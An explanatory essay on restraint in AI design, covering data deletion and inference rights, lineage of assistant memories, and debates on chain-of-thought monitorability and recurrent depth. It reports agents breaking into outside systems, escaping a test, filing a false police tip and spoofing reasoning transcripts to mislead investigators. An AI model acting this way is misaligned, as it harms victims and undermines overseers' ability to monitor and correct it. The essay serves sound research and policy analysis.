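# Giving up capabilities to keep AI systems auditable, and what it costs

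## What it means to give up a capability so a system can be checked and erased

AI assistants increasingly keep information about their users. An assistant may store what a user said last month, draw conclusions from it and act on them, for example by booking a table or sending an email. Someone may later need to find out what the system held and why it acted, and the user may want the information erased. Some designs make checking and erasing easy, while others produce a more capable system in which one or both are nearly impossible.

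Restraint here means knowingly not building, or not using, a capability that is within reach. A company that leaves out a feature for guessing users' illnesses from their shopping exercises restraint only if it could have built that feature. The debate draws on privacy law and engineering, where people worry about personal data, and on AI safety research, where they worry about systems whose reasoning nobody can follow.

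### Checking and erasing

Auditability is the degree to which an authorised party, such as a regulator, a court's expert or the company's own staff, can reconstruct and check what a system holds and why it acted. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. It says an agent's decisions and actions must stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". It uses a separate term, legibility, for whether people can understand the reconstruction.

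Even a very long log can lack the information an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an audit has to establish: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. For example, if a rule requires the user's approval before the agent uses a certain tool, but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule.

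Auditing a system does not strictly require understanding the model's inner workings. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a capacity for independent assessment against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. Nian and colleagues likewise base their audits on actions such as file operations and database queries, and leave out most of the model's internal state. A record of these actions shows what a system did, but it is harder to establish why, and the dispute over readable reasoning is partly about whether such a record is enough.

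Deletability is the degree to which an operator can remove a given person's data, and everything made from it, on request. The usual legal reference point is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. This principle, called data minimisation, means collecting and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs.

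In Article 17, the European Parliament and Council gave people the right to have a company erase, without undue delay, personal data it already holds about them. The right applies only on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn consent. Even then, a company may keep what it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.

Neither article mentions derived inferences, which are new statements about a person that a company's system works out from data rather than getting from the person. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the EU's privacy advisory body, treated these inferences as "new" personal data in its guidance on the GDPR, *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). It gave the example of a company inferring a person's state of health from food shopping records combined with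 data on the foods. The Working Party read the right to erasure as covering both the input data and the resulting profile.

California has taken a similar position on access. In *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022), state Attorney General Bonta and deputy Lee concluded that a consumer's right to know what a business has collected extends to inferences the business generated internally. The opinion's examples include "married" and "likely voter", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California AG Interprets Inferences Under CCPA*. The question Bonta and Lee considered did not cover erasing those inferences.

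### How a language model learns, and what it writes before it answers

Most of these assistants run on a language model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units. The connections between units have different strengths, represented by numbers called weights. The model gets its knowledge from training rather than from rules that people write. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the network huge numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. For text, the network is mostly trained to predict the next word or piece of a word.

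This first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights using sample answers, people's ratings, or tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

Training produces one large set of numbers, called weights, with no separate place for each document. Each sentence in the training text, such as one about somebody's divorce, changes a great many weights by a tiny amount each.

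A user's later conversations with the assistant do not change the model's weights unless the developer trains on them, as *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) points out. The assistant's software stores the conversations outside the model and places some of them in the model's input, called the context, when it needs a reply.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a justification. A reasoning model worked through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

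Developers train models to do this because it helps them solve harder problems. As a side effect, a person can read that the model considered a pencil. The text is not a transcript of the underlying computation, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it did not always match the reasoning behind the answer.

### Four things a developer can decline to do

A developer can stop at four different points, and people who argue about restraint often have different ones in mind.

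A system can be designed to collect less data. An assistant that never stores conversations, or that keeps a postcode instead of a location history, leaves less to audit and erase. But cheap storage encourages companies to keep more, and the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party warned that they gather more than they need in case it proves useful.

A system can collect data and decline to infer new facts from it. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party separates collecting data, analysing it for correlations, and applying a correlation to an individual, so a company can keep a customer's shopping list without using it to guess at their health. Such guesses can be accurate. The Working Party's guidelines cite work in which Kosinski, Stilwell and Graepel used Facebook "likes" and a little survey information to predict whether a user was Christian or Muslim, and were right 82% of the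 time. This restraint is hard to apply to a language model, which can draw a conclusion from three suggestive remarks in its context while composing a reply and store nothing. In practice, declining to infer may only mean not writing the inference down or not acting on it.

A developer can use data, and even infer from it, but choose not to train a model on it. An operator can find and delete text stored in database rows, but model weights have no equivalent rows. A developer that keeps users' conversations out of training gives up whatever the model would have learned from them.

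Another capability that can be given up is computing in a form that nobody can read. A model can do more of its work in written text or more in the internal numbers that pass between its layers, which researchers call latent reasoning. One way to increase latent reasoning is recurrent depth, where the model runs the same layers several times before writing anything. Giving up this capability need not involve personal data.

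Limiting the data an AI system keeps mainly makes deletion easier, while limiting computation that people can't read makes the system easier to audit. A developer can do either without the other. For example, one assistant might store no user data but reason in numbers that nobody can interpret, while another might write out every step in plain English and keep ten years of messages.

Developers also hold capabilities back because the output would be harmful in itself. A model that gives good instructions for a biological weapon is dangerous even if its reasoning is in plain text and there is a record of every document it was trained on. The research priorities that Bengio and colleagues set out include shared filters to keep weapons-relevant content out of training data.

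One way to tell this motive from a concern with legibility is to ask whether the objection would remain if we had perfect tools for inspection and erasure. The objection to a model that reasons in unreadable numbers would disappear, but the objection to the weapon instructions would remain. The illness guess falls in between, since a person may object to a company guessing at her health even if she can easily delete the entry.

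### One deletion, worked through

Suppose a woman uses an assistant that remembers. Over a week she mentions that she has stopped eating bread and pasta, that she has a hospital appointment, and that her sister has coeliac disease, an illness in which gluten damages the gut. On Sunday the model summarises the week. From the summary it writes a note that the user probably has coeliac disease, and from the note a standing instruction about restaurants. She supplied three facts. The fourth, her likely illness, is a derived inference. A complete record of what came from what would look like this:

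| Item | Content | What the model had in its context when it wrote the item |
|---|---|---|
| A | "I've stopped eating bread and pasta" | nothing (the user wrote it) |
| B | "I'm at the hospital on the 14th" | nothing (the user wrote it) |
| C | "My sister has coeliac disease" | nothing (the user wrote it) |
| D | Summary of the week | A, B, C |
| E | "User probably has coeliac disease" | D |
| F | "Suggest gluten-free restaurants" | E |

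Now she deletes C, perhaps because her sister's health is not hers to share. If the software removes only C, the guess stays in E, its practical effect stays in F, and the sister may well still be in D. This is deletion residue, information that someone can still recover from summaries, profiles or model weights after the source is gone. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests for it directly.

Searching for the deleted words does not help much. A search for "sister" finds C and perhaps D, but misses E and F. Ohrimenko describes a similar case in which a user wants an assistant to forget that they live in Paris. Deleting the two messages that match the request leaves two later replies from which anyone could work out the city.

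The table makes the job mechanical. You start by finding every item that has C in the right-hand column, which gives D. You then do the same for D, which gives E, and for E, which gives F. When nothing new turns up, you delete them all. The model didn't have C in its context when it wrote F, so a check that went back only one step would have missed the link between them.

Ohrimenko defines deletion in this way, as the removal of a message and of everything the model wrote with that message in its context, directly or through intermediate messages. Any system that supports deletion, she argues, has to keep such a record of provenance. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, call the record lineage and give the rule a formula. For a set Φ of deleted items, the set to erase is

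Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅},

where Anc(o) is everything that item o descends from. Here Cl({C}) = {C, D, E, F}.

Whether E should be deleted is debatable, because A and B remain and both still hint at the illness. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes a milder rule that removes an item only if no valid source for it survives. D has two surviving sources, so D stays, and E and F stay with it. That saves a summary that may be mostly about other things. It also keeps a guess about the woman's health that her sister's diagnosis probably did most to prompt, which seems a poor result for someone who thought she had withdrawn the diagnosis.

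The strict rule also has a gap. A and B are still on file, so the model may make the same guess again the next time it has both in its context. *MemCut* (2026) shows what that depends on, using the case of a user who wants an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm belonging to the wife of the company's finance chief. The fact rests on four links, each supported by two messages, and the assistant loses the fact once both messages for any one link are gone. If the coeliac guess needed the sister, deleting C and its descendants is enough to stop it from coming back. If bread and a hospital visit are enough to support the guess, it can come back until the user deletes one of those too. Lineage covers only the information the model used, so it can miss other information that would support the same guess.

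### What mixing does to the record

All of this assumes that items can still be told apart in the record. The summary in the example drew on three messages, but real ones draw on far more. In a simple approximation by Ameur and colleagues, if users delete a random fraction p of their messages, an item made from f of them survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. If p is 1%, an item with four sources has a survival probability of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, so some 4% of such items are lost. With a hundred sources, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so nearly two thirds are lost.

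Their measurements on LoCoMo, a set of long test conversations, support this. When a model summarised whole sessions with earlier summaries in its context, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it worked from four turns at a time, the loss was 3.8%. The lineage was complete in both set-ups, but with whole-session summaries, so many memories depended on so many turns that a small deletion request erased most of them.

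Many systems do not keep the lineage. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, observe that lossy summarising destroys the trail that a deletion would have to follow. Without the right-hand column of the table, nobody could tell from the wording of E whether it came from the sister, the hospital visit or a doctor's letter. Keeping the column also creates a conflict, because audits need records and erasure removes them. Ding and colleagues note that if a log must never be altered, honouring a deletion request would break that rule.

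A trained model is the extreme case. If the table had a row for the weights, its right-hand column would contain the whole training set, and the strict rule would require the developer to discard the model and train a new one whenever one person asked for erasure. Ameur and colleagues therefore list what the weights already contain among the things that no storage scheme can remove. To keep the woman's three remarks erasable, a developer has to either leave them out of training or rely on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them.

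## The case for not building what cannot be inspected or erased

People who favour restraint would leave the woman's remarks out of training, because they don't want her privacy to depend on how well unlearning works. They also think that if nobody can list what a design holds about a person, erase it, or find out why the system acted, the developer should choose another design, even a less capable one. Privacy scholars and AI safety researchers have each developed parts of this case, but few of them would accept all of it.

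### Rights over inferences that nobody can list

The law lets people see, correct and erase what a company holds about them. To use those rights, a person has to know at least roughly what there is to ask about. If a system reaches conclusions about her that even its operator can't list, she has the rights but can't use them. On this view, a company shouldn't draw conclusions about people that it can't list.

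Much of the legal groundwork for this argument comes from *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019). It calls inferences "economy class" personal data under the GDPR, because a person's rights weaken when the company itself is the source of the information. If a developer bought a guess from a data broker that one of its users has coeliac disease, it would normally have to tell her within a month. It has no such duty when its own AI assistant makes the guess. She can still request a copy of her data, but she may not know there is a guess to look for, and the company may withhold parts that would expose trade secrets.

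The rights to correct and erase data are also weaker for inferences. A woman might use a blood test to disprove a guess that she has coeliac disease, but a borrower whom a bank labels "high-risk" has no fact that would disprove the label. A company can also refuse to erase an inference if it has an overriding interest in keeping it, such as preventing fraud.

Wachter and Mittelstadt trace much of this to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2014 the Court held that people applying for Dutch residence permits were entitled only to a summary of the personal data in their files, not to the officials' legal analysis. In 2017 it accepted that an examiner's comments on Peter Nowak's exam script were Nowak's personal data, but said he would have to challenge them through the exam's own procedures. On Wachter and Mittelstadt's reading, data protection law governs what goes into an assessment but does little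 to regulate the assessment itself.

They propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could then challenge it. For the coeliac note, the developer would have to defend using the sister's diagnosis and produce figures on how often such guesses are right. It would also have to explain why restaurant suggestions need a guess about illness when the assistant could ask about food.

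This is a demand for justification, not a ban on building. It becomes an argument for restraint once you add that a company can't justify in advance an inference it doesn't know its system is making. If a model formed an impression of a user in its internal numbers, the company would fail to meet the demand even if the impression were accurate and harmless.

The Court has since given inferences more protection. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that the published data was sensitive because a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from the name. A company holding such data may therefore need explicit consent, or another of the GDPR's exceptions, even if it never makes the inference itself. In February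 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the secret to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, could have weakened this protection by narrowing the definition of personal data. A profile attached to a code might then have fallen outside the law for a company that could not link the code to a person. In February 2026 the presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate, circulated a compromise text without the new definition. The text also appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article on automated decisions, according to *Assessment of the first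 draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) describes the data protection part of the package as moving more slowly than the AI part. As of mid-2026, the data protection part was still in negotiation and the package had not changed the legal status of inferences.

The argument assumes that people can control only what someone can list. A strict version would forbid many systems that most people accept. A spam filter estimates the intentions of everyone who writes to you. A bank's fraud model scores every payment, and showing customers the scores would help thieves. A music service may represent a listener's taste as numbers that nobody can translate into statements.

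Wachter and Mittelstadt's threshold would spare most of these, but someone has to judge which inferences are high-risk, and that is difficult if nobody can read them. The 2022 ruling is also hard to limit, because a shopping list can reveal an illness. Critics already complain that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" (e.g. Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). The argument seems strongest for systems that store conclusions about health, credit or employment and act on them, and it is much weaker for systems that use a guess once and discard it.

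### Evidence of why a system acted

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) say in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not sacrifice accountability for capability. They wrote after a series of incidents in which AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems. In one incident they list, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

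If an AI agent sent a false tip, a log of its actions would not be enough to decide what to do about it. The agent might have believed the tip, thought it was in a simulation, obeyed a user, or wanted to distract from something else. The log would show the same message in each case, but the remedies differ. The developer might need to retrain the model or fix the test environment, or a prosecutor might need to charge the user.

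Many laws also depend on intent. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The person who gave an agent its task may have intended nothing of the kind. An earlier paper, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), discusses designing agents to obey human laws. Anyone checking such an agent would want evidence of what it was trying to do.

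The best evidence now available of a model's reasoning is usually its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, points out that training typically rewards the final answer and does not grade the reasoning text directly. The text may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

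Investigators relied on readable reasoning in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who took part, said the investigation would have been greatly undermined if the agents had reasoned in internal numbers instead of text. Alex Mallen, another researcher, doubted that the investigators could have uncovered half of what they did without the chains of thought. Both comments appear in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026.

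The same investigation also gives reason to treat such evidence as useful but potentially misleading. Henry objects that a chain of thought is the system describing itself, and these agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts. METR found small-scale spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts.

Readable reasoning also helps only if someone keeps the transcripts. LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must preserve. A developer could give up latent reasoning and still leave investigators no better off by deleting the transcripts after a week.

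Courts have never been able to see into people's minds, so they infer intent from outward evidence such as writings and speech. *Mens ReAI?*, a newsletter essay on AI and legal personhood, points out that the law doesn't require a brain scan. This counts against the more basic assumption that accountability requires a view into the mind of whoever acted. That assumption would also rule out hiring people, since their thoughts can't be read either.

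Supporters of restraint can fairly reply that an AI agent's chain of thought is the nearest thing it has to a human suspect's writings, so moving the reasoning into internal numbers removes a kind of evidence courts already use. A human suspect also has a history, acquaintances and something to lose, which help a court work out a motive.

How much it matters why an agent broke in also depends on the legal rule. If legislators made developers liable for any break-in by their agents, regardless of intent, a victim would only have to prove that the agent did it. The agent's reasons would still matter for preventing further break-ins.

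Most people also accept some systems that give no reasons. A hospital can check the record of an image classifier that flags possible tumours against biopsies, even though the classifier writes no chain of thought. The argument applies better to agents that act in many settings, where nobody can test the results in advance and a single bad action may do serious damage.

### Why even a small step draws objections

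Both arguments so far allow a little opacity where the stakes are low. The argument from precaution allows much less, because opacity that is easy to add can become hard to remove once products depend on it. Supporters of this argument therefore want limits in place before developers add any.

Memory systems show how deletion becomes harder to introduce over time. Ameur and colleagues found that small deletions destroy a lot of memory when an assistant summarises whole sessions. A company that had worked that way for years and then introduced strict deletion would wipe out memories its customers had come to rely on. Summarising in small pieces from the start would have been far easier.

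Mallen similarly expects that groups of agents might come to communicate in neuralese, latent reasoning that replaces text, because it is more efficient. If they do, going back to models that think in natural language would be a huge sacrifice.

The argument became a public dispute in September 2026, after a report that OpenAI had used a limited amount of recurrent depth in its Astra model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines" (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

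OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in its frontier models was within a factor of two of the depth in GPT-4, a 2023 model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, thanked him for keeping the depth low but called the direction worrying and feared that other companies would go further. Kahn found the same concern among several experts, who worried less about Astra's own readability than about the precedent.

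Greenblatt was concerned that developers might be able to increase a model's recurrent depth gradually, with little or no extra training. In an ordinary model, the number of layers is fixed before training, and adding more makes training slower and more expensive. A looped model reuses its layers, so a developer may be able to add loops later. Huginn, an academic model trained with an average of 32 loops, could run with 64. A company could therefore release a model with a modest number of loops and add more when a competitor pulled ahead. Rob Miles, who also commented on the report, expected companies to do this because he saw no clear point at which they would stop.

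Some people want a rule with no exceptions because each extra loop may look like a small loss of readability for a useful gain, so a developer who weighs each one separately may never refuse one. Hashim reports that some see any such step as "crossing the Rubicon", because they want a norm that nobody ever trades monitorability for performance. Greenblatt was less absolute, saying he would be a lot less concerned if the model used only a few loops and adding more brought little benefit.

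It is unclear whether developers would keep adding loops. *What is neuralese?* treats partial recurrence as an obvious step towards full recurrence and gives no reason to expect companies to stop. The published models surveyed in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* give some reason to think they might. The largest looped model in the literature, from July 2026, uses two loops, far fewer than the much smaller Huginn. That may mean a few loops are the best use of computing power, though nobody has published a direct test at the scale of the leading models.

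Deciding what counts as the first step is the harder problem, because every language model does some of its work in numbers people can't read. A model with 32 layers run twice performs about as many steps in a row as a model with 64 layers run once, and there is no inherent reason it should be harder to monitor. A ban on loops would forbid the 32-layer model but allow the 64-layer one, which is a kind of model most people who use AI already accept.

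A limit on opaque serial depth, the number of steps a model can chain together without writing readable text, would treat the two alike. But researchers disagree about how high the limit should be. Fabien Roger once proposed that a model no longer relies mainly on text beyond 100,000 steps. By his estimate, GPT-3, a model from 2020, uses about 400 steps in a single pass, so a limit set there would allow about 250 passes without readable text. Geoffrey Irving, after asking specialists in circuit complexity, thinks a limit has to be very low to achieve much.

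The rule would therefore be a convention, set at some point on a scale that developers have been moving up for years. Adler's red line is also firmer than anything in the 2025 paper that many people trace it to. Hashim quotes the paper's request that developers study how readable reasoning "can be preserved".

A convention can still be worth having if compliance is easy to check and the technique is very tempting. *Astra is hard to monitor* rejects absolutism in general, arguing that some gains would be worth some loss of monitorability, but accepts that a flat legal ban on a particular technique might be better than a race. The ban would rule out some harmless looped models. Enforcing either the ban or a limit on depth would require an outsider with the authority to inspect a company's architecture. In September 2026 the public had an anonymous source's account of Astra and Pachocki's reply,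 and could not independently check either.

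## The case for keeping the capability and building better tools

Opponents of restraint agree that someone should check what powerful systems do. They would prefer that an outsider with the authority to inspect a company's architecture test the finished model instead, and they think inspectors should develop tools that work on capable systems. They argue that a developer who limits a system to what inspectors can read today gives up real benefits to suit methods that may soon be out of date.

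### Reading a simple model or auditing a complex one

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, the economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) work out when this view is right for credit scoring, though not for AI agents. They consider a lender that wants accurate predictions of who will repay, and a regulator who might also want similar approval rates across ethnic groups, or loans that hold up in a recession. The lender's best model may combine hundreds of variables in ways the regulator can't follow.

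The regulator has two options. She can restrict the lender to a model simple enough to read in full, such as a sum of points for five facts about the borrower, and then she controls every part of it. Or she can allow any model and audit it through a short summary, which Blattner and colleagues call an explanation. To produce one, an auditor fits a simple formula (a linear regression) that approximates the complex model's scores from a few chosen variables. The regulator dictates the weights in that formula. The lender has to make its model match them, but can do what it likes with everything the formula leaves out.

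Both options cost her something. A simple model can't express some of what she would ideally want. A complex model can, but it also keeps any disagreement between her and the lender that the audit fails to pick up. Let L be the lender's preferred model and R the regulator's. Let a be the variables in the audit and s the variables in the simple model. When L and R differ in the scores they would give to the same borrowers, Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with the complex model exactly when

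min E[(L − R − b·a)²] < min E[(R − c·s)²],

where E is the average over borrowers and each side uses whichever weights, b or c, make it smallest. The left side measures the disagreement that the audit misses. The right side measures how much of the regulator's ideal model is lost when she insists on simplicity.

Suppose a credit score depends on whether a borrower has missed a payment and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. Half of all borrowers have missed a payment, half have a credit line, and the two facts are unrelated. The regulator can read only one of them. She and the lender agree that a missed payment should lower the score by 10 points and a clean record should raise it by 10. The lender also wants to add 6 points for having a credit line and subtract 6 for not having one. The regulator would add or subtract 4 instead, because she thinks credit lines are a weaker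 sign of safety in a recession.

If she insists on a simple model that uses only missed payments, every score is 4 points away from her ideal, so the average squared error is 16. If she allows the complex model and audits its use of missed payments, the lender keeps its 6 points, every score is 2 points off, and the average squared error is 4. The complex model is better for her even though she audited a variable they already agreed on.

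Now suppose she thinks a credit line is a bad sign and would subtract 4 points for it. The simple model still has an error of 16. With the complex model and the same audit, the lender adds 6 points where she would subtract 4, so each score is 10 points off and the error is 100. She should then restrict the lender to the simple model. If she audits the credit line instead, the lender has to use her figure, and the error drops to zero.

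So the choice of audit matters. Many explanation tools pick the variables that best summarise a model's overall behaviour, which in this example means missed payments. Blattner and colleagues show that a regulator should instead use what they call a targeted explainer, which picks the variables that best capture her disagreement with the lender.

In some conflicts of interest, the best choice is a complex model with no audit. A hospital may buy a screening tool from a vendor whose usual patients are younger than the hospital's own. If both agree on how likely each type of patient is to be ill, a fully flexible model suits them both, because it can predict the risk for each type accurately. If the hospital made the vendor ignore diagnosed heart conditions, the tool would have to average the risk across people with and without one, and an average based on the vendor's younger patients would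 be wrong for the hospital's older ones. This result holds only if the vendor has enough data on every type of patient the hospital sees.

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Their complex models used 518 variables, while the simple models and the audits used five each. In one test, the regulator wanted smaller differences between ethnic groups, and the lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%.

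| Model | Approval rate of majority minus minority (percentage points) | Mean squared error in predicting repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, audit of the best overall summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

With the targeted audit, the gap between groups almost disappeared, and the model still predicted repayment better than either simple model. Both the regulator and the lender were better off than under the restriction.

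This is good evidence against a general rule of using only models that people can read in full. Researchers dispute how much accuracy readable models lose, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they often lose none. But where the loss is large, the result is hard to avoid.

The lending result is less helpful to someone who wants to keep an AI agent that nobody can interpret. The regulator knew what worried her, so she could look for the variables that best predicted ethnicity. An AI developer who fears that a model has learned the wrong aims usually doesn't know which ones. That developer is like a regulator who audits missed payments because she has never thought about credit lines, and in that case restriction worked better. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and can hold the lender to the audit. An audit of this kind also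 doesn't help with deletion, so anyone who trains on personal data has to rely on unlearning, which may not work.

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) compares rules that apply before training, between training and release, and after release. A rule set before training, such as a ban on certain inputs, is rigid because the regulator writes it without seeing the model. Penalties after release come when borrowers have already been harmed, and they may punish a lender for a recession it didn't cause. Between training and release, the regulator can run the model on test cases and judge the decisions it would make. A regulator can't do this with human loan officers, because nobody can write down in advance everything they will decide.

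A ban on recurrent depth would be a rigid rule, while a test of how well people can monitor a finished model would apply between training and release. Gillis and colleagues add that the advantage of testing depends on its cost. Counting a model's loops is cheap for anyone with access to the architecture, but establishing what an agent would do across thousands of unfamiliar tasks is expensive, so a regulator with a small budget might reasonably settle for the cruder rule.

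### Whether readable reasoning is too fragile to protect

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI safety researchers, unlike the regulator in the lending model, can't count on their audit tool to keep working. During the dispute over Astra in September 2026, he wrote that readable chains of thought were always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. He admired the effort people had put into protecting them and thought it had been worthwhile. But he objected to making it a principle that the reasoning must stay legible to humans, because he expected any strategy built on that to fail eventually. He wanted people to look for ways of making models legible that went far beyond the chain of thought.

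There is good evidence that monitoring models through their written reasoning is fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' lack of control over their reasoning text as reassuring. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra had far more control than its predecessors. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) then looked for causes. It found that as a model gets better at predicting text in pre-training, it can also solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, and training on text produced by other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call control and the ability to solve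 problems without written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides further evidence for the link with text prediction. This is a problem for supporters of restraint, because if ordinary progress in pre-training makes written reasoning less necessary, a developer that gives up recurrent depth slows the decline in monitorability without stopping it. To stop it, the developer might also have to give up better pre-training, which comes close to not building better models at all.

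Some of Achiam's colleagues expect interpretability, the study of a model's internal numbers, to replace reading the chain of thought. One, who posts as roon, argued that people should preserve the ability to monitor models by whatever means works, and predicted that within a year interpretability-based monitors would match or beat those that read the chain of thought. OpenAI already uses probes of a model's internal activity as the first layer of its monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

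Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation disagreed with Achiam, replying that if something is useful now and has no long-term replacement, the fact that it will break one day is no reason to break it early. Achiam answered that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was itself a bad strategy. Shavit then pointed to a body of research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring the technique's reliability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, for example, introduced tests for this purpose and noted that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Shavit seems right that a fragile tool can still be sound if its users can tell when it is failing, and the tests did detect the decline in Astra.

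Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, disagreed with roon that interpretability makes readable reasoning unimportant. He called the chain of thought the best current tool for both safety and interpretability. One practical reason, according to Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, including Nanda, is that simply reading the chain of thought works so well that it is hard to tell whether more sophisticated methods have made much progress. Nanda wasn't very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but thought a slide towards large numbers of loops would be very bad.

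Ryan Greenblatt doubted roon's timetable and didn't expect strong, working interpretability tools within a year. He conceded that interpretability tools might overtake chain-of-thought monitoring by then, but only because the chain of thought might have lost nearly all its value, which would not be encouraging. He also found it unsettling to depend on AI systems to decode what other AI systems are thinking.

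The two sides of the Astra dispute are closer than they sound. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides had co-written the 2025 position paper, which recommended monitoring the chain of thought alongside other methods. Achiam and his critics disagree about how much to give up for chain-of-thought monitoring, which will probably stop working eventually. He did not propose making reasoning unreadable on purpose, and his critics did not claim that it would stay readable forever.

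Whether restraint is worthwhile depends largely on when readable reasoning stops being useful and when interpretability is ready, and nobody knows either date. Suppose readable reasoning would remain useful for one more year without restraint and for three with it. If interpretability is ready in three years, restraint spares developers two years with no good way to monitor their models. If interpretability takes ten years, restraint shortens that gap from nine years to seven, and developers may wonder whether the lost performance was worth it. If interpretability is ready next year, as roon expects, restraint gains them nothing. Greenblatt's and Nanda's doubts about the tools therefore strengthen the case for restraint more than any claim about how good the chain of thought is today.

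Developers may also be able to repair the reasoning text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. If it also works on the largest models, developers could keep some capabilities that they would otherwise have to give up. It wouldn't fully solve the problem for models with many loops, because text can be a good guide to an answer and still omit much of the computation that produced it.

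### What users go without

The harm that restraint does to users is easy to underestimate, because almost nobody hears about a warning that an assistant never gave, whereas people do hear when a system leaks a secret or breaks into a company.

The woman in the coeliac example gave up bread and pasta before her hospital appointment. The usual blood test for coeliac disease can miss it in someone who has already given up gluten. An assistant that put her remarks together could suggest that she ask her doctor about this before the appointment. The guess seemed excessive as a basis for restaurant suggestions, but it would be useful here. An assistant that never guesses at illnesses wouldn't warn her, and she might get a false all-clear and stay ill for months longer.

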